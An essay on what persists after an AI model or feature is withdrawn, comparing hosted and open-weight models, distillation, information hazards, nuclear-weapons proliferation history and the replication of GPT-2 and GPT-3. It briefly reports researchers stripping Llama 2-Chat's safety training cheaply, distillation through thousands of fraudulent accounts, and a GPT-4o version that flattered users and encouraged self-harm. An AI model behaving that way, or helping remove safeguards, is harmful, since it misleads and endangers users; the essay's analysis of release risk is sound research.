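# What persists after an AI capability is withdrawn

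## What withdrawing a capability removes and what it leaves

To comply with a US export control directive, Anthropic switched off two of its AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back about two weeks later. In the meantime, its users had lost access to the model but kept whatever they had learned and saved from it.

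A withdrawal ends access to an AI model, or to one of its features, after people outside the provider have used it or seen it work. A suspension is a temporary withdrawal. Providers withdraw models and features because of misuse, faults, legal orders or second thoughts about risk, and a plan to launch first and pause if problems appear depends on being able to withdraw them. Stopping new use is very valuable, but a pause only cuts off access, and by then some consequences of the release no longer depend on access.

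### What the provider controls

How far a withdrawal reaches depends mostly on who holds the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Whoever has a copy can run it and alter it. A hosted model runs only on its provider's servers: users send requests through an app or a programming interface and get answers back, but never receive the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. (People often call such models open source. That is usually wrong, since most of their developers keep back the training code and data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.)

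Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the controls a host has over a model: monitoring, rate limits, spotting odd activity, investigating abuse, revoking a user's access, updating the safeguards and discontinuing the model. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Toh and Jain point out that the host loses all of these controls over any copy that is downloaded. A host can also restrict a model without shutting it down. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists options that range from restricting particular users, capping frequency of use and blocking single features or uses to full shutdown.

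In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published that model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports over 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month from the hosting site Hugging Face.

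Bengio and colleagues think that removing an open-weight model's files from hosting sites puts a significant barrier in front of casual malicious users. It does not stop anyone who has already stored a copy, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that users can pass weights from one computer to another whatever the developer wants. A copy can also become more dangerous than the version the developer released. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

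### Four things that can outlast access

If a provider completely shuts down a hosted model and nobody has stolen the weights, people who saw the model work still have a feasibility proof, meaning public evidence that something is possible. A recording of a model breaking into a test network is a feasibility proof even if viewers learn nothing about how the model did it.

Users also keep the outputs a model has already produced. A saved image, a working program or a list of software flaws is as useful after the shutdown as before. In distillation, a developer trains another model on such outputs, giving it part of the original model's ability. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September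 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) made a broader accusation, naming six firms. Anthropic is accusing competitors and the US agencies are accusing a rival state's industry, but Reuters found a similar pattern in Chinese material. Its review of more than 300 papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, published as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), found Chinese organisations using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways. Withdrawing a hosted model prevents further collection but doesn't remove the outputs rivals already have. Since campaigns of this size take time, a model that was public for a few days presumably leaves rivals less to train on than one that was public for a year.

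Copied files and workflows can also remain after a capability is withdrawn. The files may be weights, code or data. A copied workflow is a method, recipe or tool set-up that others reproduce after seeing it used. It often remains usable after the model it was written for is gone, because its owner can use it with another model, though the results may be worse.

Attackers' changed beliefs are harder to observe. They overlap with the feasibility proof, but they are held by particular people and cover more than whether an attack is possible. They include which targets seem poorly defended, which tools are worth learning, and whether an attack is worth trying. Such beliefs can change even if no model is released. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists among the hazards of testing models for dangerous abilities that published results could demonstrate a new offensive technology, and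 that competing developers could learn they are behind and give up some safety to catch up.

What can remain differs with the thing withdrawn:

| Withdrawn | Feasibility proof | Outputs already produced | Copied files and workflows | Changed beliefs of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a hosted model | Yes | Images, text or code that users saved | Prompts and tool set-ups, but no weights | Yes |
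| A whole hosted model | Yes | Saved answers, including any that rivals used for distillation | Prompts and tool set-ups; weights only after a theft or leak | Yes |
| Open weights | Yes | Yes, and copies go on producing new ones | The weights themselves, and every altered version | Yes |
| A scientific paper | Yes | Whatever data the paper contained | The method, if the paper gave it, in every saved copy | Yes |

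The first and last columns do not vary because they depend on what people saw, not on where the files are. The large difference depends on whether the weights were released. Withdrawing a hosted model at least stops it from producing new answers, while withdrawing open weights leaves the capability with everyone who kept a copy.

### Idea, data and attention hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual vocabulary for this kind of harm. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it, and sorts such hazards partly by the form the information takes.

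A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which "may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer requires". He adds that a demonstration alone can prompt others to replicate what was shown. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already known. If a country's public discussion dwells on defence against viral attacks, an adversary may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than conventional explosives.

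Withdrawal affects data, idea and attention hazards differently. Shutting down a hosted model that would have given out dangerous details removes a source of data hazards, at least for anyone who had not yet asked for them. It has no effect on an idea that is already public. It can make an attention hazard worse, because a conspicuous removal attracts attention. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden thing is valuable. He mentions Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller after the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

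Bostrom was cataloguing these harms, though, and said he would not try to settle how common or serious they are. Doing so would require an account of when information changes what people do.

### Why a feasibility proof can start new projects

Take an actor deciding whether to begin a project: a company that wants to match a rival's product, or a criminal group that wants a tool. Let f be the actor's belief that the thing is possible at all, s its chance of success if so, V the value of succeeding and C the cost of trying. The actor begins if

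f × s × V > C

If V is 100, C is 20 and s is 0.5, an actor who thinks the idea has a one-in-five chance of being possible (f = 0.2) expects a return of 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 at a cost of 20. The project is worth −10, so the actor doesn't pursue it. Once somebody demonstrates the capability, f rises to 1, the expected return rises to 50, and the same project with the same staff and budget is worth +30. It is still worth +30 if the provider withdraws its product the next day, because f is still 1.

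The tipping point in this example is f = 0.4, which is C / (s × V). A demonstration changes an actor's decision only if their f was below 0.4 beforehand.

A demonstration that also gives away the method raises s. At s = 0.8 the project is worth +60. But the method matters most to the weak. An amateur with s = 0.1 expects a return of only 10 even when f = 1, so the bare proof leaves the project at −10. A recipe that lifts s to 0.4 brings it to +20. Feasibility proofs, then, mainly move capable actors, and methods move less capable ones, which is roughly the line between Bostrom's idea and data hazards. (No recipe takes s all the way to 1, partly because of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and that written instructions do not carry.)

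An episode in mathematics shows that believing something can be done prompts others to try it, even when no weapon is involved. On 1 September 2026, researchers at OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. They set their newest internal model to work on all the open ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the decision in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026): "We were curious if ours could do it too." OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 88 hours after the first agents started, the researchers had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. The company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

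The rumour was overstated. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Even so, the rumour, which included no method, helped start a project that then succeeded. It is less clear how much it helped, because OpenAI gives equal weight to a jump in its model's performance, which raised s in the same week that the rumour raised f. Buckmaster also questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned of from the pair's work. OpenAI denies having seen that work before its release and says the two proofs differ significantly.

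The formula holds V fixed, but rivalry can raise or lower V. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that publishes verified evidence of a danger. Its competitor learns that rushing is riskier than it thought, but also that the laboratory is probably further along, which makes catching up more valuable. In Ding's numerical example, speeding up is worth −1.4 to the competitor beforehand and +1 after a mandatory report reveals the hazard. Voluntary warnings encourage the competitor less, because laboratories with leads to protect are more likely to keep quiet and the competitor takes this into account. If the lead is too large to close, learning of it discourages the competitor from speeding up.

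An attacker has less reason to be discouraged, because they benefit from a break-in whether or not someone else demonstrated the technique first. But defenders also see the demonstration, and every flaw they patch lowers the attacker's s.

### When a demonstration adds little

The argument against worrying about this is that many actors already had little doubt that the capability was feasible. For someone who put f at 0.9, the project was worth +25 before the demonstration and +30 after it, so they were going to begin anyway.

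Substitutes, meaning other models or methods that give an actor an adequate version of the withdrawn capability, also weaken the effect. If a tool already on hand supplies 70 of the 100 in value, a new project can add only 30. Its expected return at f = 1 is then 15, so at a cost of 20 it is not worth starting, however convincing the demonstration. Anthropic made a similar argument when it objected to the June 2026 directive, writing that the flaws at issue were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the availability of substitutes is a relevant consideration.

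Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues published a framework for estimating it for open-weight models. They reviewed seven kinds of misuse and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They judged it low in some areas, including the automated search for software flaws. By April 2026 an unreleased Anthropic model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, so a low estimate can become outdated. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk, each acceptable compared with the one before, can add up to a large one. Because nobody can recall open weights, each release also becomes one of the existing models that the next is compared with, which makes the next one look harmless.

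Whether a given demonstration did damage therefore depends on what the people who saw it already believed and what they could already use. Dates help somewhat in judging this. Ding recommends checking a competitor's reaction to a warning against its existing schedule, and the same check works for attackers and imitators. A project is probably an effect of the demonstration if it begins within weeks, among people who had shown no interest and had no substitute, but not if it was already under way.

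## The atomic bomb after Hiroshima

On 6 August 1945 the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and anyone with a radio could learn that such a weapon worked. Very few people outside the American project knew how to make one. Several other countries then built their own, and historians have studied how they did it. This makes the bomb the best-documented case for studying how much knowing that a technology works helps people who don't know how to build it.

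In *Cybernetics and Society*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" towards it, and that the atomic bomb's possibility was the one secret the United States might have kept. Once that secret was out, he expected scientists anywhere in the world to manage the rest within a few years. The fifty per cent was a figure of speech, and his estimate of a few years proved too short for most countries.

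### German physicists hear the news

In August 1945 the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recording their conversations. Most of them had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project, in which Werner Heisenberg was the most influential scientist. In June 1942 the project's researchers had told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources they had, and Germany gave up the attempt.

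German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* covers the evening the physicists heard about Hiroshima. At dinner Heisenberg said he didn't believe a word of the news. Otto Hahn, who had co-discovered nuclear fission, had thought a bomb was another twenty years away. At nine o'clock they listened to the official announcement and realised the news was true. They immediately stopped arguing about whether anyone could build a bomb and started guessing how the Allies had done it, and at least one of the guesses was right.

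Later that night Hahn asked Heisenberg how much uranium a bomb would need. Heisenberg answered that he had "never worked it out" because he had never believed that anyone could obtain uranium pure enough. He tried an estimate on the spot. Bernstein and Cassidy show in *Bomb Apologetics* that his method was wrong and that, with correct arithmetic, it implied a bomb too heavy for any aircraft of the war. On 14 August, eight days after the news, Heisenberg gave his colleagues the outlines of a proper calculation. Bernstein and Cassidy find no convincing evidence that he had done it before.

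Heisenberg, a leading physicist, spent five years on uranium research without doing a basic calculation, because he thought the answer was useless. He did it within about a week of learning otherwise, which is a clear example of how proof of feasibility can prompt research. But he had only done a calculation, and he knew the size of the explosion from the news. Bernstein and Cassidy stress that the Germans had left all the really hard problems untouched.

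The Germans also learned from the news roughly how much money and labor the bomb had required. They talked about £500 million and as many as 180,000 workers, and Heisenberg said they would not have had "the moral courage" to ask their government for 120,000 men in 1942. Even if someone had proved to them in 1942 that a bomb was possible with those resources, they might have decided against it.

Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's protégé, offered another explanation that evening: the physicists had failed because they did not want to succeed. Bernstein and Cassidy reject this as a flattering story the group worked out after hearing the news. They point out that Weizsäcker had suggested a possible bomb material to the German army in 1940. They think the scientists had convinced themselves that a bomb was unfeasible in wartime Germany, partly for sound economic reasons and partly because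 they overestimated some technical difficulties. Claims made afterwards to have known all along are weak evidence either way, but the disbelief at dinner supports Bernstein and Cassidy because it came before anyone had a failure to explain.

### What the Smyth Report gave away

On 12 August the US government published its history of the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had commissioned it from the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Smyth later recalled that President Truman made the final decision to release it, on the advice of Groves and others. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the Smyth Report described the secret laboratories and factories and explained the basic physics of fission and the chain reaction.

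Smyth and Groves had nearly opposite reasons for wanting the Smyth Report published. Smyth thought citizens needed to be informed to decide nuclear policy wisely. Groves wanted to limit what people could say, because thousands of staff were about to go home. His foreword threatened anyone who disclosed more than the report did with severe penalties under the Espionage Act. He also asked for more scientists' names in the text, because he feared that people who felt overlooked would give away secrets while claiming credit.

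Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, used Smyth's letters to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, to trace what the censors removed. They kept the basic nuclear physics and cut the engineering of the bomb, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Hanford, the plutonium works, had used a fifth of the project's resources but got two paragraphs in the report. Groves justified cutting the metallurgy and chemistry by saying that an average scientist would find such work extremely difficult without supplies he could not get. Smyth admitted he was "not entirely clear" how to apply this criterion.

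Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the Smyth Report, the official 1945 history of the bomb project, "brilliantly misleading" because it credited the bomb to physicists when the harder work was in engineering and chemistry. The report can't have misled the Soviet government much, since it had spies at Los Alamos.

The censored version was still useful to other countries. The Americans had pursued several approaches at once because they did not know which would work. Smyth disclosed that they had succeeded in producing two bomb materials, plutonium and a form of uranium. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues in *Knowing Machines* that later programmes could therefore save a lot by concentrating on one approach, and that this helped the early Soviet project considerably. A country that knows which approaches work still lacks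 most of the method, but it knows more than the bare fact that a bomb is possible.

### The Soviet programme

"I would like to know what Stalin is thinking this evening," Heisenberg said at Farm Hall. He assumed that Soviet physicists could build a bomb too.

Soviet intelligence had learned of the Western work on the bomb as early as September 1941, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, and in June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the small Soviet project, could not tell his colleagues about the spying, so he presented the information as his own suggestions in meetings and seminars and left them to do the research independently, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of David Holloway's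 history *Stalin and the Bomb*.

Yet Soviet leaders felt no urgency, even when the Americans were about to test their first bomb. A KGB officer put this down to the doubts of Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the order for a full-scale programme. MacKenzie describes a sudden change from a modest research effort to an all-out national priority.

The Soviet leaders therefore had much of the method before they had proof of feasibility that convinced them. Spy reports could be mistaken or planted, so they were much easier to doubt than a destroyed city. But MacKenzie gives two reasons for the change: the proof that the task was not impossibly hard, and the threat the Soviet Union saw from the West. Hiroshima made the bomb look both more feasible and more valuable at once (raising f and V in the earlier formula). The war was also ending, which freed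 people and money. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed to Stalin's decision.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. In September 1945, Groves had told the War Department to expect it to take about ten years, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, although he gave three different ranges within three months. Groves did not know about Fuchs's spying, which may explain some of the difference, but not necessarily all of it.

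The evidence suggests a smaller contribution from espionage. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, received Fuchs's material in the second half of 1945. His team was already working on its own design but decided that a copy would be safer. He later maintained that the stolen information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Khariton had a reputation to protect, but the size of his staff fits his account. His first request, for 70 people, seemed surprisingly large, but he ended up needing many times that number. According to Weapons and Warfare, the project also lost eighteen months to problems with the reactor that made its plutonium.

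MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account on a company blog, reports that historians credit espionage with speeding up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. This estimate is rough, and historians were still identifying spies in 2019, when The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* reported that Oscar Seborer had passed on design information between 1944 and 1946. If the estimate is right, without spies the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, five or six years after Hiroshima.

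Even those five or six years would not measure what the feasibility proof was worth, because the Soviet Union also had strong physicists who had started work before 1945, the Smyth Report, and a dictator willing to spend whatever the project needed. The proof probably explains much of why the all-out effort began in August 1945, but much less of why it took four years rather than ten.

Other countries' programmes help a little, because they had different amounts of help. MacKenzie's chronology gives these approximate dates:

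| Country | Work began | First test | Started from the American design? | Designers had worked at Los Alamos? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | – | – |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Yes, through espionage | No |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes, largely from memory | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

France took about as long to build a bomb without the American design as Britain did with the design and more than twenty scientists who had been at Los Alamos. MacKenzie warns against reading much into the durations, since the programmes differed in urgency and funding and each had to produce its own bomb material. But none of the later programmes was faster than the original American one, regardless of how much help it had received.

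France is also the best example of a feasibility proof mattering without a new threat. Many people there had believed that only a superpower could build a bomb. Britain's successful test in 1952 undermined that belief, according to MacKenzie, and the French government committed itself to building a bomb in 1954. Everyone had known since 1945 that bombs were possible, but Britain's test showed the French that a country like theirs could build one. A demonstration by an equal can therefore matter years after one by someone far stronger. MacKenzie thinks China's test in 1964 had a similar effect on developing countries.

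### Three physicists and a library

In spring 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, one of the two American weapons design laboratories, began testing how far a newcomer could get with public information. The test was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb, and National Security Archive (2025) published its surviving records. The laboratory picked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists had little or no experience of nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

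They had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield. They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical support. They had to submit questions to a supervising committee in writing, because the organisers worried that a raised eyebrow might reveal whether they were on the right track.

The laboratory had expected the experiment to take a year. It took three, though it required only about three person-years of work. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later, and in April 1967 the laboratory gave the final design a "hypothetical test" on paper. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, told the team it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima's. The experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could produce a credible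 design.

Dobson and his colleagues listed two advantages they had over wartime Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb could be built, and they had two decades of published work on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. The experiment can't show how much each advantage helped. That would have required a second team with access to the same published work but no knowledge that a bomb was possible, and by 1964 there were no such physicists.

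The experiment had other, more important limits. The team never built the weapon, and it assumed that its imaginary country had factories, several hundred workers and a supply of plutonium, for which it budgeted $60 million in plant alone. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The participants also recorded possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in the open literature, so they may have had slightly more help than the rules allowed. The experiment is good evidence that secrecy no longer protected the basic design by the mid-1960s, but it is of little use for judging how easily a country could turn a design into a bomb.

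### Could the bomb be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that most of the difficulty lies in that second step. They conclude that if building a bomb takes skills that exist only in the people who practise them, nuclear weapons can be at least partly uninvented, because those skills will die out once the practice has stopped for long enough.

They contrast tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, with explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy. They accept that the explicit knowledge about nuclear weapons will remain available unless there is a social catastrophe. But after a gap of, say, two generations, a country that wanted a bomb could not just follow the old documents and would have to go through something like the original process of invention again.

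Part of the evidence is that the first designers badly misjudged the job. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists might solve the theoretical problems. The future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to bother joining Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be easy once the material was available. Less than three years after the laboratory was first planned, it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously.

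MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the weapons laboratories. By then, after decades of effort to make their knowledge explicit, the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines. They still insisted that the programs could not replace judgement, which they had learned by working with experienced colleagues and seeing their designs tested. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States.

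Countries that tried to copy the bomb had difficulty even when they knew its design. British scientists returning from Los Alamos wrote a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work done there. They could list the bomb's parts clearly but often did not know how to make them. In 1944 British planners had imagined an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers. Decades later, according to US officials, China gave Pakistan a proven design, but Pakistan still needed several years to master it.

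MacKenzie raises most of the objections to this himself. Designers had a motive to emphasise judgement because they used it to argue against a ban on nuclear testing, though he replies that the minority who favoured a ban also thought judgement was essential. As far as he could establish, every foreign programme's first test worked, which is surprising if the skills are so hard to acquire. Some of the skills also survive in civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives, and he cannot rule out a quicker route to a crude weapon. Above all, he finds it hard to imagine people ceasing to believe that nuclear weapons are possible, and that belief alone makes reinvention more likely.

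So uninvention would at best restore the difficulty of building a bomb, without restoring the doubt that once discouraged people from trying. That could still be valuable, because other countries would have time to notice a slow and expensive rebuilding effort. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) goes further, treating disarmament as dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, with the loss of tacit knowledge as one part.

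The Nth Country Experiment is consistent with this. Its three participants produced a design from explicit knowledge, but building the bomb would have taken hundreds or thousands of people. Frank himself told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that real understanding was much harder to pass on.

### Why software is different

Even with Fuchs's drawings, the Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb. Someone who steals a program has almost no work left to do, because a copy does whatever the original did, whether or not the thief understands how it was written. The same is true of the weights of an AI model, which reproduce skills that no one has ever put into words. A leaked model would keep working even if all its developers retired. MacKenzie notes that machines can come to embody knowledge that was once tacit, so that people buy a skill instead of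 learning it. Software takes this further than any machine tool, since copying it costs almost nothing.

Iraq's nuclear programme shows the limits of copying software. By 1991 Iraq had bought advanced equipment from Western companies and obtained computer programs relevant to weapons design. The programs presumably ran as well there as anywhere else. Yet after more than a decade Iraq still had no finished design, and MacKenzie reports that its main weakness was a lack of skilled people. Copying a program transfers only the part of a job that the program does. That can be nearly all of the work of finding flaws in other software, but when a job ends in a workshop or laboratory, someone still has to learn the rest by practice.

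The tacit-knowledge argument also still partly applies when a developer withdraws a hosted model whose weights nobody has copied. A rival then has to train its own model, much as the French had to design their own bomb, and its progress depends partly on whether its staff have trained similar models.

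## GPT-2 and the models rebuilt from published results

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, and over the following months outsiders trained their own. Withholding the model left the public in much the same position as withdrawing it would have. People had proof that such a model could be built, some sample outputs and a technical paper, but not the full model's weights.

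OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It could continue a given opening coherently for a page or more, though a good sample usually took a few tries. OpenAI published a much smaller version but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

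OpenAI wrote that some researchers could already reproduce its results, but that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give everyone more time to discuss the consequences. A day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summed up the complaints of many academics, who said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to get media attention.

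OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August. It released the May version partly because many others could by then train something similar. It published the full weights on 5 November, which *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) puts at 264 days after the announcement.

### Two attempts to copy GPT-2

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. The AI company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington both chose a staged approach like OpenAI's. By then the public still lacked a full-sized copy mainly because these groups were holding back too.

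Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, nearly ended OpenAI's withholding of the full GPT-2 model in June 2019. He announced that he had rebuilt the model and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on the project. Google provided the expensive part, a week on a cluster of its AI chips, free through a programme for researchers.

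Leahy's model matched GPT-2 in size but performed much worse. His *Addendum* compares how well the two predict three standard texts, with higher scores meaning worse predictions. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while his model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released. OpenAI had not published all its training settings, so he had guessed some, and he blamed the poor result on differences in his set-up.

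He decided not to publish. He thought somebody might use his model as a shortcut to a better one, but he mainly wanted researchers to get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before anyone built something truly dangerous.

Two master's students at Brown University, who had no experience of language modelling either, did publish a copy of GPT-2 in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimate in *OpenGPT-2* that the cloud computing, which Google again provided, cost about $50,000. They rebuilt the dataset from OpenAI's description by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They trained the model with code adapted from Grover, a model built by a team from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington, and kept most of Grover's settings. Their model scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran.

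Leahy and the Brown students both had OpenAI's paper, but the Brown students also had code that had already trained a good model of the same type. Two projects are too few to show how much the code mattered, though the comparison suggests that a developer can withhold its own largest model, as Grover's did, and still help others copy another developer's model.

OpenAI's decision also gave people a reason to copy the model. The Brown team said it was replicating GPT-2 because OpenAI had not released the largest version. The decision delayed the public release of a comparable model by about six months, and OpenAI withheld its own weights for more than two months after that.

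### What OpenAI learned about misuse

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full GPT-2 model. It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

OpenAI's research partners had shown that misuse was possible. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI was more willing to release it. OpenAI also built a detector that caught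 about 95% of the full model's text, but considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

The lack of visible misuse is weak evidence that the delay prevented harm, because the Brown copy had been public since August and no spam campaign was known by November. That is a short time, and such campaigns are hard to spot, but the more likely explanation is that GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth using. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models became more coherent.

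Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019, later said that people can foresee a risk correctly and still misjudge when it will arrive and how severe it will be. He called this "a big problem" when such forecasts are used to justify present policy (quoted in Willison, 2024). The cost of training once kept most people from building a GPT-2, but in January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of the same standard for about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

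### How models like GPT-3 spread

GPT-3 was much harder to copy than GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper on the 175-billion-parameter model in May 2020, but gave users access only through its own servers. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier examined nine models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of GPT-3-like, which meant similar in design and purpose and at least comparable in ability. He drew on public documents, his own estimates and exchanges with about 30 experts.

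Google's DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it for another year. The first successful deliberate replication, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the paper. Researchers could download its weights if Meta approved their request. Cottier estimates that Meta's final training run cost $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, partly because chips had improved.

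The main obstacle was getting enough computing power, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such large models. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had publicly built a GPT-3-like model on its own in those two years.

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up development, ahead of donated computing and open-source training tools. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers, but according to him they had not realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve when developers make them larger. He guessed that if OpenAI had not published its papers, it would have taken about six months longer (90% range: one to 18 months) for anyone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the research on scaling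 behind it.

Published methods also helped, and their effect is easier to estimate. Cottier thought that disclosing all of a model's training settings saves someone replicating the model about 8% of the computing cost. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, saved roughly a month by using GPT-3's published settings, but then lost about two months because no suitable training code was public. Meta, with more staff and money, lost about two weeks for the same reason.

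This roughly fits the earlier formula that proof of feasibility mainly motivates capable actors, while methods matter more to weaker ones. EleutherAI, like Google, knew about GPT-3. That was enough to prompt an attempt to match it, but EleutherAI did not have enough computing power to succeed.

Cottier acknowledges that his estimates are rough. Many span a factor of ten, and all his cases come from one narrow field over about two years. His ranking of publicity first is particularly hard to check, because it depends on what managers at a few companies believed before and after May 2020.

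### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, found that limited or closed access to language models had become more common since GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies.

OpenAI gave few details about its next major demonstration. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024, introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

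OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a model is rewarded for good results, and that o1 kept improving with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm. It also showed users only a summary of o1's raw reasoning, partly to protect its "competitive advantage".

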